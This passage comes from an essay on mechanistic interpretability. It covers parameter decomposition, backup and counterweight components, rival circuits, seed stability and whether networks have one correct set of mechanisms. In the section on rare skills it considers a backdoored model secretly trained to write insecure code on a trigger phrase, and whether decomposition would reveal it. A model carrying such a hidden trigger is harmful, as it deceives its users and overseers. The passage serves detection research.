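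The weight of the penalty on frequent use is another choice. With the weights they used, a subcomponent that the model needs once in a batch of text adds 0.0003 to the penalties per use, before averaging over the batch, while one that it needs 1,023 times adds 0.0012 per use. The widely used subcomponent therefore has to help four times as much per use to be worth keeping whole. A heavier penalty would favour many specialised parts over fewer general ones.

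These settings differ from a task because they apply to everything the model does. A researcher who accepts more error will lose the subcomponents with small effects first, but she doesn't choose whether to study brackets or pronouns.

Bushnaq and his co-authors suggest testing only the ablations that people might realistically perform. They also limit the test to any "input we care about", so whether a decomposition succeeds still depends partly on what someone wants to use it for.

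### Rare skills and hidden triggers

A car's airbag makes no difference on an ordinary journey, so a mechanic with records of a million journeys without a crash would conclude that it does nothing. She could easily find out what it does if she thought of testing a crash.

Language models may have skills that are nearly as rare. Bushnaq and his co-authors counted a subcomponent as unused if its average importance was below one in a million, so they would have counted one as unused if the model fully needed it on only one token in two million. Training also averages errors over all the text, so a failure on a very rare kind of text hardly affects the loss.

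*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder can slightly reduce its error by dividing a common structure, such as a circle, among more and more features, possibly at the expense of learning rarer ones. A shortage of room is less likely to explain anything missing from the four-layer model's decomposition, since nearly three-quarters of the available subcomponents went unused. The penalty on frequent use doesn't put rare skills at a disadvantage either, because it penalizes each use of a rarely needed subcomponent less.

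A hidden trigger is a harder case. Suppose someone secretly trains a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase never occurs in the text researchers use for the decomposition. The components must add up to the model's weights, so they must include the weights that respond to the phrase, but nothing in the procedure would collect those weights into one component.

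When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran an ordinary decomposition on the five-feature toy model with only one feature in the data, the weights for the other four features ended up scattered among components that the model never used. Their own method would leave those weights in the catch-all. A researcher would not see a mechanism for the missing features in either case.

If the phrase ever came up, she might notice that something was missing, because the intact model would write insecure code while a model rebuilt from the subcomponents marked as needed might not. This check is only a suggestion, and a mismatch wouldn't prove that anything was missing. The importances would come from a predictor that had never seen the phrase, so the predictor could be wrong about subcomponents the researchers had already found.

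Researchers who start from tasks wouldn't find the trigger phrase either, unless they suspected there was one. But once they knew the phrase, they could study the model's response to it directly. The task-relative account has this advantage because it lets researchers specify a behaviour that the training data never calls for.

How damaging this is depends on whether the training data defines the mechanisms or is only evidence about them. If the data defines them, a network has no mechanism for responding to a phrase that was never in its data, which seems wrong when the network plainly responds to it. Two networks trained on different text could also have different mechanisms even if, by an extraordinary coincidence, they ended up with identical weights and so behaved identically on every input.

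Williams and colleagues raise the related question of whether what a part of a network represents depends on inputs, outputs, training examples or other parts. They leave it open.

If the data is only evidence, the two networks have the same mechanisms, and each developer has an incomplete record of when they are used. Sharkey's hopes for the method fit this view better. He told Filan that he would ideally like to get the same parts from a model's training data, from a permuted version of that data, and from a large enough subset of it. If the data defined the mechanisms, he would have no reason to want different data to give the same ones. He still expects sufficiently adversarial data to break the method.

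The evidential reading is therefore more plausible, but it is a weaker claim. Researchers who adopt it have to argue that their data was broad enough to reveal the network's mechanisms, because they can't say that the parts they found are mechanisms by definition.

### Models without a fixed dataset

The training distribution of the four-layer model is easy to specify because its developers trained it once, on a fixed collection of text. Many newer models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own attempts at a problem and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Each attempt becomes part of the model's input as it continues writing, so the inputs change as the model learns. Many of them come from earlier versions of the model, with different weights.

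Filan raised a further difficulty about models that write out long chains of reasoning. Such a model runs once for each token it writes, then reads that token on the next run, so a mechanism may be spread over many runs. Sharkey thought it still made sense to study single runs, partly because researchers need a way to check whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it computes. That answer doesn't settle which inputs researchers should use.

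One option is to use text that the finished model produces. Cho and colleagues did this for a different reason, which was that companies often don't disclose their training data. They gave each model only the start-of-text marker and let it generate text, assuming that the output would resemble its training data. They didn't apply this to models trained by reinforcement learning, but the same procedure would work there.

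Free writing is an imperfect substitute, though, because it leaves out the prompts that people would give the model and can leave out rare material. Gemma 2B wrote 121 million tokens for the experiment, but about 17,000 of the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary never appeared. A model with a hidden trigger would probably not write the trigger phrase by chance.

Another option is to look only at what the later training changed. Bushnaq and his co-authors suggest subtracting a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and decomposing the difference. Doing the same for reinforcement learning would separate what it added from what the model had already learned from text.

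Supporters of the data-driven account would still need inputs on which to test the pieces of that difference. They could use the attempts the model wrote during training, its conversations with users, or the original text, and each might give different parts. With such a model, they can still say that nobody picked a behaviour, but they have to choose which data to use.

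## When shared use fails to pick out a mechanism

Even when researchers agree on the training data, grouping a network's parts by when the network needs them can put parts that work independently in the same group and separate parts that work together. Tests on a chosen task also produce errors, but often in different cases.

### Parts that are always in use

The mechanic put the bicycle's frame in a group of its own because it was the only part in the notebook that mattered on every ride. If she had also listed the wheels, their row would have matched the frame's, and she would have grouped the wheels with the frame.

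The four-layer language model has several parts like this. In its second layer's attention, one query subcomponent matters on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. (An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing their keys with the current token's query.) With about 10,000 components, the description-length formula favours merging these two unless α is above roughly 360 bits. Anything else the model needs nearly all the time, including a key subcomponent in the last layer, would be merged into the same group, even if the members do different jobs.

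Bushnaq and colleagues used other methods to work out what the pair does. They calculated from the weights how strongly the query and key respond to each other at different distances in the text, and found that the response is strong for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. When they removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had been attending there, while removing other query subcomponents in that layer made no visible difference. So the pair directs attention to the previous token or one shortly before it. To learn this, they had to choose what to measure, much as the task-relative account recommends.

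The same query subcomponent is also part of a second mechanism, in which it responds to a key subcomponent that matters on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This response is strongest at longer distances and directs attention back to the last boundary in the text. The grouping algorithm puts each subcomponent in exactly one group, so it can't assign this one to both mechanisms.

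A task test has the opposite problem, because it includes always-active parts in many different mechanisms. When the model completes "< u , v >", removing one output subcomponent in the last layer's attention destroys the prediction, while removing all the other output subcomponents there only lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues call this one a "bias" subcomponent and suspect that it mainly keeps activations at their typical size. A removal test would count it as part of the bracket-closing mechanism, and probably of many others.

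Craver and colleagues accept something similar for the bottom bracket of a bicycle, and say every known mechanism needs stable structures of this kind. Interpretability researchers can also set such parts aside. The tests in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) keep "always on" neurons running while removing the other neurons outside the group under study. This makes the group easier to study but leaves the "always on" neurons unexplained.

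### Duplicates

Some parts are hard to classify because the effect of removing one depends on whether another is still there. Here are the two simplest cases:

| Parts left in | If A and B are duplicates | If A and B cancel out |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Output unchanged | Output unchanged |
| Only A | Output unchanged | Output changes |
| Only B | Output unchanged | Output changes |
| Neither | Output changes | Output unchanged |

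If A and B are duplicates, the any-combination requirement ensures that at least one of them counts as needed. But the importance loss is lower when only one is kept, and nothing in the method determines which one.

The method could also keep half of each, if two halves are enough to preserve the output. Late in training, however, two importances of 0.5 add about 1.52 to the importance loss, while keeping A alone adds 1. The method could instead mark A as needed on some inputs and B on others, which the frequency penalty favors. If the network needs one of them 100 times, the penalty is proportional to 666 when it is always A, but to 567 when A and B are each used 50 times. The duplicates would then look like two mechanisms with different uses. This follows from the formulas but may not happen in practice.

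Language models seem to have backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments in which disabling one attention layer made another layer contribute more. This was surprising because nobody disables layers in normal use, so the spare capacity looks like a waste of weights. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads and to the whole pretraining distribution, although the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

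The indirect-object circuit has the best-documented backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that normally copy the right name to the output. The right name's score had been 2.57 above the wrong name's, and this lead shrank by only 0.28, leaving the odds in favour of the right name at about three-quarters of their original value. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times the damage expected from the heads' individual effects.

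To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once without them. They rank the candidates by how much the effect of removing them grows when the main heads are missing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking scored about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

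They also prove that, in some networks, a completely dormant backup can't be distinguished from an irrelevant part by its activation, its gradient or the effect of removing it alone. This is a problem for parameter decomposition too. If the method marks the main part as needed, its masks never remove that part, so the backup never becomes active. The backup could then have an importance of zero on every input and appear unused. Real backups are less perfect, which pushes the method somewhat toward selecting the main part.

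Redundancy can also be partial. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* examines a group of six neurons labelled "an + vowel" by testing all 64 ways of keeping some and removing the rest:

| Neurons kept | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| The most important neuron only | 0.68 |
| That neuron and its best partner | 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The main neuron is not sufficient alone, but four of the five possible partners can each bring the divergence below 0.5 when paired with it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) mentions an even more extreme case, a very sparse circuit in a large language model in which no single connection is necessary.

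Not every mechanism has a compact backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, researchers removed the animacy circuit from each of four models and searched again by the same method, but found almost nothing that could replace it. They caution that a backup spread over many connections could still exist.

Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys, which normally both work at once. They count both as part of the mechanism, even though removing one may change nothing, because both lie on a causal path from input to output. This seems better than counting only one, chosen arbitrarily. But it doesn't obviously cover a dormant backup, which contributes nothing until something else fails.

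Craver and colleagues also mention an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie that could help. A part would belong to a mechanism if it is a necessary member of some set of parts that is enough to produce the phenomenon. If a divergence below 0.5 counts as producing the phenomenon, four of the main neuron's partners would qualify, because each completes a pair that meets this threshold. Craver and colleagues say someone still has to work out how to combine this idea with their own account.

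### Parts that cancel out

Two common task tests give different results when the effects of two parts cancel out. Both parts seem relevant when researchers remove them one at a time, but irrelevant when researchers remove everything outside a proposed circuit that leaves them both out. The any-combination requirement resolves the disagreement by counting both parts as needed.

Grouping complicates this answer. The network needs A and B on the same inputs, so the algorithm would normally merge them. But if they always cancel exactly, removing the merged component wouldn't change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues note that testing subcomponents separately is stricter than testing the components they form. Their algorithm groups subcomponents only after training, and it counts a group as needed whenever any member is. The researchers don't know whether this causes serious problems, but they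 suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training.

Cancellation may also explain some apparent backups. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers gradually weakened these neurons' signal and then reversed it, while measuring how much the later parts of the model contributed to the answer.

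A backup that switches on only in an emergency would contribute nothing at first and then start abruptly. Most of the parts instead followed a straight line:

contribution = own contribution + γ × strength of the main signal

The signal's strength is 1 in the intact model, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is fully reversed. Suppose a part's own contribution is 1 and its response to the signal, γ, is −3. The part contributes −2 in the intact model, so it opposes the right answer. It contributes 1 when the main signal is gone and 4 when the signal is reversed. Someone who only removed the main neurons might think a backup had taken over, although the part had been responding to them all along.

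Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They selected parts whose weights affect words for truth or falsity, so the proportion may differ for other parts. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

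This matters for decomposition because a counterweight is already in use. Removing it alone changes the output, so the method should mark it as needed, but the method could miss a dormant backup. Gong and colleagues describe the backups in the indirect-object circuit as dormant, yet methods that examined only the intact model still found them somewhat better than chance. That fits the idea that at least some of them are active before anything is removed. But the straight-line rule has been shown for only one kind of question and one circuit, so it probably shouldn't replace the idea of backups altogether.

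### Parts that work together at different places

Defining mechanisms by shared use will merge separate mechanisms if the network always needs them together. Filan's steering wheel and speedometer, for example, would count as one mechanism. A test on a well-chosen task could tell such mechanisms apart.

The reverse mistake is to separate parts that belong together. This is easy to do in language models because one mechanism can act at several positions in a text. For example, the query subcomponent that responds to linking verbs works with a key subcomponent that responds to "it", as in "it is unusual". Bushnaq and colleagues found the connection in the weights and then confirmed it on examples. The pair sometimes also directs attention to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

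The grouping algorithm can't detect that these two subcomponents work together, because it counts subcomponents as used together only if the model needs both at the same position. Here the model needs one at "it" and the other at "is". If the model never needs both at one position, the merging rule keeps them separate however small α is. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give another example, induction heads, whose query and key parts may never be needed at the same token. The algorithm did group three bracket subcomponents from different layers, but the model needs all three at the same position, the opening bracket.

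A task test handles this case better. Someone who measures what the model predicts after "it is" can remove either subcomponent and see whether the prediction changes, wherever in the sentence that subcomponent acts. The data-driven account could probably handle the case too if its algorithm also counted use at different positions. This limitation therefore seems to come from the current algorithm, whereas mechanisms that always occur together are merged because of the data.

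### When a decomposition can be too robust

The any-combination requirement helps with duplicate parts and parts that cancel each other out. However, it can be too strict for a network in superposition, because an adversarial search can exploit the noise from idle circuits.

Suppose there are 10,000 idle circuits, each of which adds or subtracts 0.001 on a given input, while the real signal is 1. If the signs are random, the noise typically adds up to about 0.1 (0.001 × √10,000), which is harmless. But if the search removed every circuit that subtracts, about 5,000 would remain, and their noise would add up to about 5, five times the signal.

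To pass this search, a decomposition would have to mark many idle circuits as needed on every input. It would then lose the short description that made it useful. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the shorter decomposition valid, so they don't want a test that rules it out.

This is why the evaluation uses the same masks for a whole batch of texts. If each circuit's sign varies independently across 128 texts, the search in this example could shift the average output by only about 0.35 instead of 5. The evaluation would still detect a real flaw in the decomposition, such as a missing part that the model needs on many texts.

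They justify the weaker test by how people use a decomposition. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. The edited model should behave as before on other subjects. The subcomponents she removes are very unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated text, and if they did, the model would go wrong on that text and few others. A systematic flaw, however, could spoil the model's behaviour on many subjects.

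Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the idle circuits are "*somewhat* involved" in producing the output. A description that omits them is therefore only mostly faithful, but it is much shorter and still gives the right prediction in almost every case people care about. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes whether a circuit is in use a matter of degree, and it leaves open how many steps of adversarial search a decomposition should survive.

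One of their suggestions for improving the search is to concentrate on combinations of subcomponents that the model needs on other texts in the same batch. This could make the standard more concrete, because researchers would have to leave in combinations like these whenever they merged their explanations of several texts. A decomposition that failed on them would fail at something its users need to do.

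## Whether a network has one correct set of mechanisms

More than one decomposition might survive every reasonable ablation. The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) splits into A and B, or into its two rows, and both pairs add up to W exactly. A language model has far more weights to split, so two research groups could find different lists of parts that predict its behaviour equally well. It isn't obvious that one of them would have to be wrong.

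Bushnaq and colleagues leave open whether true mechanisms "can be said to exist in non-toy networks" at all.

### Realists, perspectivalists and sceptics

Realists think that a system has natural divisions, and that a good method finds them. One version of this view comes from Herbert Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, in which the pieces inside a component interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside it. On a bicycle, for example, pushing a pedal moves the chain a lot and the lamp hardly at all. Near-decomposability comes in degrees, so this version of realism doesn't require the parts to be perfectly separate.

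Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition was stricter, requiring that one could in principle remove a part and study it elsewhere. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, gives the example of ATPases, proteins that move ions across membranes. They occur in many mechanisms in different organisms and keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Glennan's requirement may be too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. The any-combination requirement in parameter decomposition resembles a mild form of Glennan's, because a needed component has to work whether or not the unneeded ones are present.

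Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the realist position that a trained network contains a single "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. In their view, interpretability researchers try to extract this account, and an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer.

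Perspectivalists think the investigator's interests help determine what the parts are. Carl Craver defended such a view of mechanisms in 2013. Kaiser attributes a similar position to William Bechtel, who argued that scientists impose boundaries on sets of components while pursuing particular explanations. She calls this antirealism about mechanisms, but it needn't extend to everything inside an organism. On her account, biologists identify a mechanism's components by their relevance to one behaviour, but they identify an organism's parts using all of its characteristic behaviours. If the same distinction applies to networks, the training data might reveal real parts, though the behaviour someone wants to explain would determine which of them form a mechanism.

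Some doubt that a network has discrete mechanisms at all. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They think that a language model performs a task through a dense mixture of competing and partly redundant mechanisms, and that a circuit is one of many equally valid descriptions of how it does so.

A researcher can also leave this question open. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how constructive empiricism, a position in the philosophy of science, would apply here. A constructive empiricist could use the features from a sparse autoencoder to predict and control a model without believing that the model really contains them.

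### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit with everything else deleted and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then listed every consistent way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. In the other direction, they started with two procedures for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could correspond to each intermediate step. A group counted only if changing its neurons affected the output exactly as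 changing that step would affect the procedure's result.

One search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 combinations of a circuit and a reading. A second search, which started from the two procedures, found another 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. So neither the location of the computation nor the procedure was unique.

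A single neuron can have several readings because its activation may take more than two values. Suppose a neuron simply adds the two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | "High" means above 0.5 | "High" means above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | low | low |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | high | low |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | high | high |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. A realist could fairly reply that it adds rather than computing either, and that the ambiguity comes from insisting on a description with only two values. Accepting this reply would remove many of the 45,543 combinations, though probably not all of the 85 circuits.

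A different objection to the circuits is that Méloux and colleagues tested each one with the rest of the network deleted. A circuit can pass this test while leaving out most of what the network uses, as the six subcomponents that predicted "her" showed. The researchers suggest a stricter standard, which also requires an explanation to give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. They doubt that preferring small circuits would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron.

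When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as they went from one gate to four, with no significant change beyond four. This gives some support to defining mechanisms by the training data, because a language model has to use its weights for many tasks and so may allow fewer explanations of each than a network that only computes XOR. But nobody can list all the candidate explanations in a language model to check.

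### Many circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues instead searched GPT-2 for rival circuits. They found one for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Each circuit had to work with all other connections set to zero:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

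The circuits share only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits that had less and less in common. One had just three connections, and the researchers could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three. They attribute this to the number of possible circuits, which grows so fast with a model's size that it would be surprising if only one small circuit worked.

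They conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist while the model runs normally, but the bottom row of the table makes this doubtful. Removing A leaves the model with 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections, yet it then does no better than guessing between the two names. Either B needs the 96 connections it shares with A, or B stops working when other connections are active. Either way, B is not a spare route that the intact model could fall back on. An optimiser that can choose among some 32,000 connections may be able to assemble a circuit that works alone but isn't used in that form by the model.

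*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also compute differently. Five Pythia models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D. The researchers drew tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set that mixed tokens according to their frequency. They ran the ACDC search three times for each model and token set, which produced 75 circuits.

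The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but this doesn't show that the models process those tokens differently. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. Repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits that did the same thing.

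The tests could have detected different mechanisms if there had been any. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, they confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components, and their method detected the difference. This is good evidence that a variety of circuits can come from the search rather than the model. They recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

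This gives the realist some support, since many circuits may be imperfect descriptions of one mechanism. But the realist then needs a way to decide when two circuits count as the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva argue that this always depends on a chosen level of detail. They wrote by hand six transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list in different ways, and two count. On their measure of shared structure, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting ones. Whether the four sorting procedures are one mechanism or four depends on the level of detail, but it is a fact about the networks that these procedures resemble each other more than they resemble the counting ones.

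### Whether more room produces more parts

If a network has a definite number of parts, a method with room to find more should stop once it has found them all, but sparse autoencoders don't seem to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that small autoencoders leave things out, while the features of large ones often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They advise researchers to look for another method or choose a size that suits their task, as a perspectivalist would expect.

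Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their four-layer model, repeating the adversarial decomposition with half, twice and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. Each time, the model used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 for the main decomposition uses a different threshold.) Accuracy and the number of subcomponents needed per token also stayed about the same. By contrast, when the researchers enlarged the transcoders from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the transcoders used nearly all the extra features.

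To see whether the extra features were just finer versions of the old ones, they compared the directions the features write to. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests they had split. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest.

The constant count is the best evidence in this work that the model itself limits the number of parts. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because subcomponents from different decompositions generally don't resemble each other much, and a subcomponent with no close match can't have two close matches.

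### Starting again from different random numbers

Researchers can also rerun a decomposition from a different random start, called a seed, and compare the results. Bushnaq and colleagues took each piece in one run, found the most similar piece in another, and averaged the similarities. A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| What they compared across seeds | Average best match | Same comparison before training |
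|---|---|---|
| Read directions of subcomponents | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Write directions of subcomponents | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | – |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.35 to 0.44 | – |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.61 to 0.81 | – |

The score for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by that of their write directions, so two scores of 0.5 give only 0.25. The runs agree far more than chance would predict, but they don't return the same list of parts, and ordinary transcoders agree much better.

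Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much it matters whether different seeds produce the same decomposition. Networks may be easy to train because they have so many good solutions, and the same could be true of decompositions. The researchers think there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all mechanistically faithful. They would like different seeds to agree, but care more about faithfulness.

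An average can also hide a mixture of parts that recur exactly and parts that don't recur at all. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, and checked how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

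The model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Even so, removing the unstable features harmed the predictions much less. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

These unstable features rarely came back individually, but together they covered much the same set of directions in every run, so they were not simply noise. The identity matrix in the toy model of superposition is similar, since two runs could produce the same matrix from entirely different pairs of subcomponents. A realist could therefore say that the matrix is the mechanism and that the choice of pair is arbitrary.

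Grouping subcomponents should remove this kind of disagreement. But in the language model, the groups agreed only slightly better than the subcomponents did. The cause could be the grouping algorithm, which was only lightly tuned.

The results for larger autoencoders are less encouraging. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another run responded to short fragments inside longer words. So even a feature with a clear interpretation may not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose prefer to think of an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, without claiming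 that the model "truly" uses them.

### Why agreement would not be enough

If a network has one correct set of mechanisms and a method reliably finds it, running the method with different random seeds must give the same answer. Disagreement between seeds is therefore evidence against the method, but one correct set might still exist. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to autoencoder training, which can reach many different solutions, though a better procedure might always reach the same one.

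A method can easily give the same result every time without finding the one correct set of mechanisms. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, always divides W into A and B. It would do so even if the network only ever received the inputs (2, −1) and (−1, 2), for which W's two rows give the simpler account. Splitting every matrix into neurons is also perfectly repeatable. The transcoders that agree best across seeds still split their features when they are made larger.

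Autoencoders can also learn similar features because they started from the same random seed. Another group had reported that autoencoder features match well between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that those autoencoders had all started from the same seed, which probably explains part of the match.

Success on toy models doesn't settle the question either. In the five-feature model, the features are independent and usually absent, so the data give researchers good reason to expect five mechanisms. Recovering them shows that a method can find mechanisms where they are expected, but it doesn't show that other networks have one correct set to find. Ordinary text has no such list of independent features. Even in the toy network with 50 neurons, researchers didn't know how many mechanisms to expect in the output matrix.

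### Whose measure of simplicity?

A realist needs some way to choose among decompositions that fit equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of faithfulness doesn't always provide one. Splitting W into A and B gives the same activations on every input as splitting it into its rows, so both splits match the network perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also regard explanation as a kind of compression, and could prefer the split that gives the shorter description of how the network handles its data, but the answer would then depend on how they measure length.

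Bushnaq and colleagues have no principled measure of simplicity, so they count ranks, penalize frequent use, and set a penalty, α, for each rank-one piece. Suppose the model needs two rank-one subcomponents equally often, and half the inputs that need one also need the other. With 9,972 components, the merging rule combines the two when α is below about 6.6. A researcher who sets α to 5 would therefore report one mechanism, and a researcher who sets it to 10 would report two, although they agree about every ablation.

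A perspectivalist would expect the groups to depend on α, because researchers want different levels of detail and choose α accordingly. This dependence doesn't make the groups arbitrary, since α doesn't affect when each subcomponent is needed.

Simon's idea suggests a better argument for realists. If a network is nearly decomposable, most pairs of subcomponents should be needed either almost always together or almost never. If the shared fraction is always above 95% or below 5%, then for pairs used equally often, the rule gives the same answer for any α between about 0.35 and 126, so the choice of α would rarely matter. If the fractions are instead spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the groups will keep changing as α changes, and it would be hard to argue that any one grouping is the network's own. Bushnaq and colleagues did not vary α systematically, so their results don't show which case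 is closer to their model.
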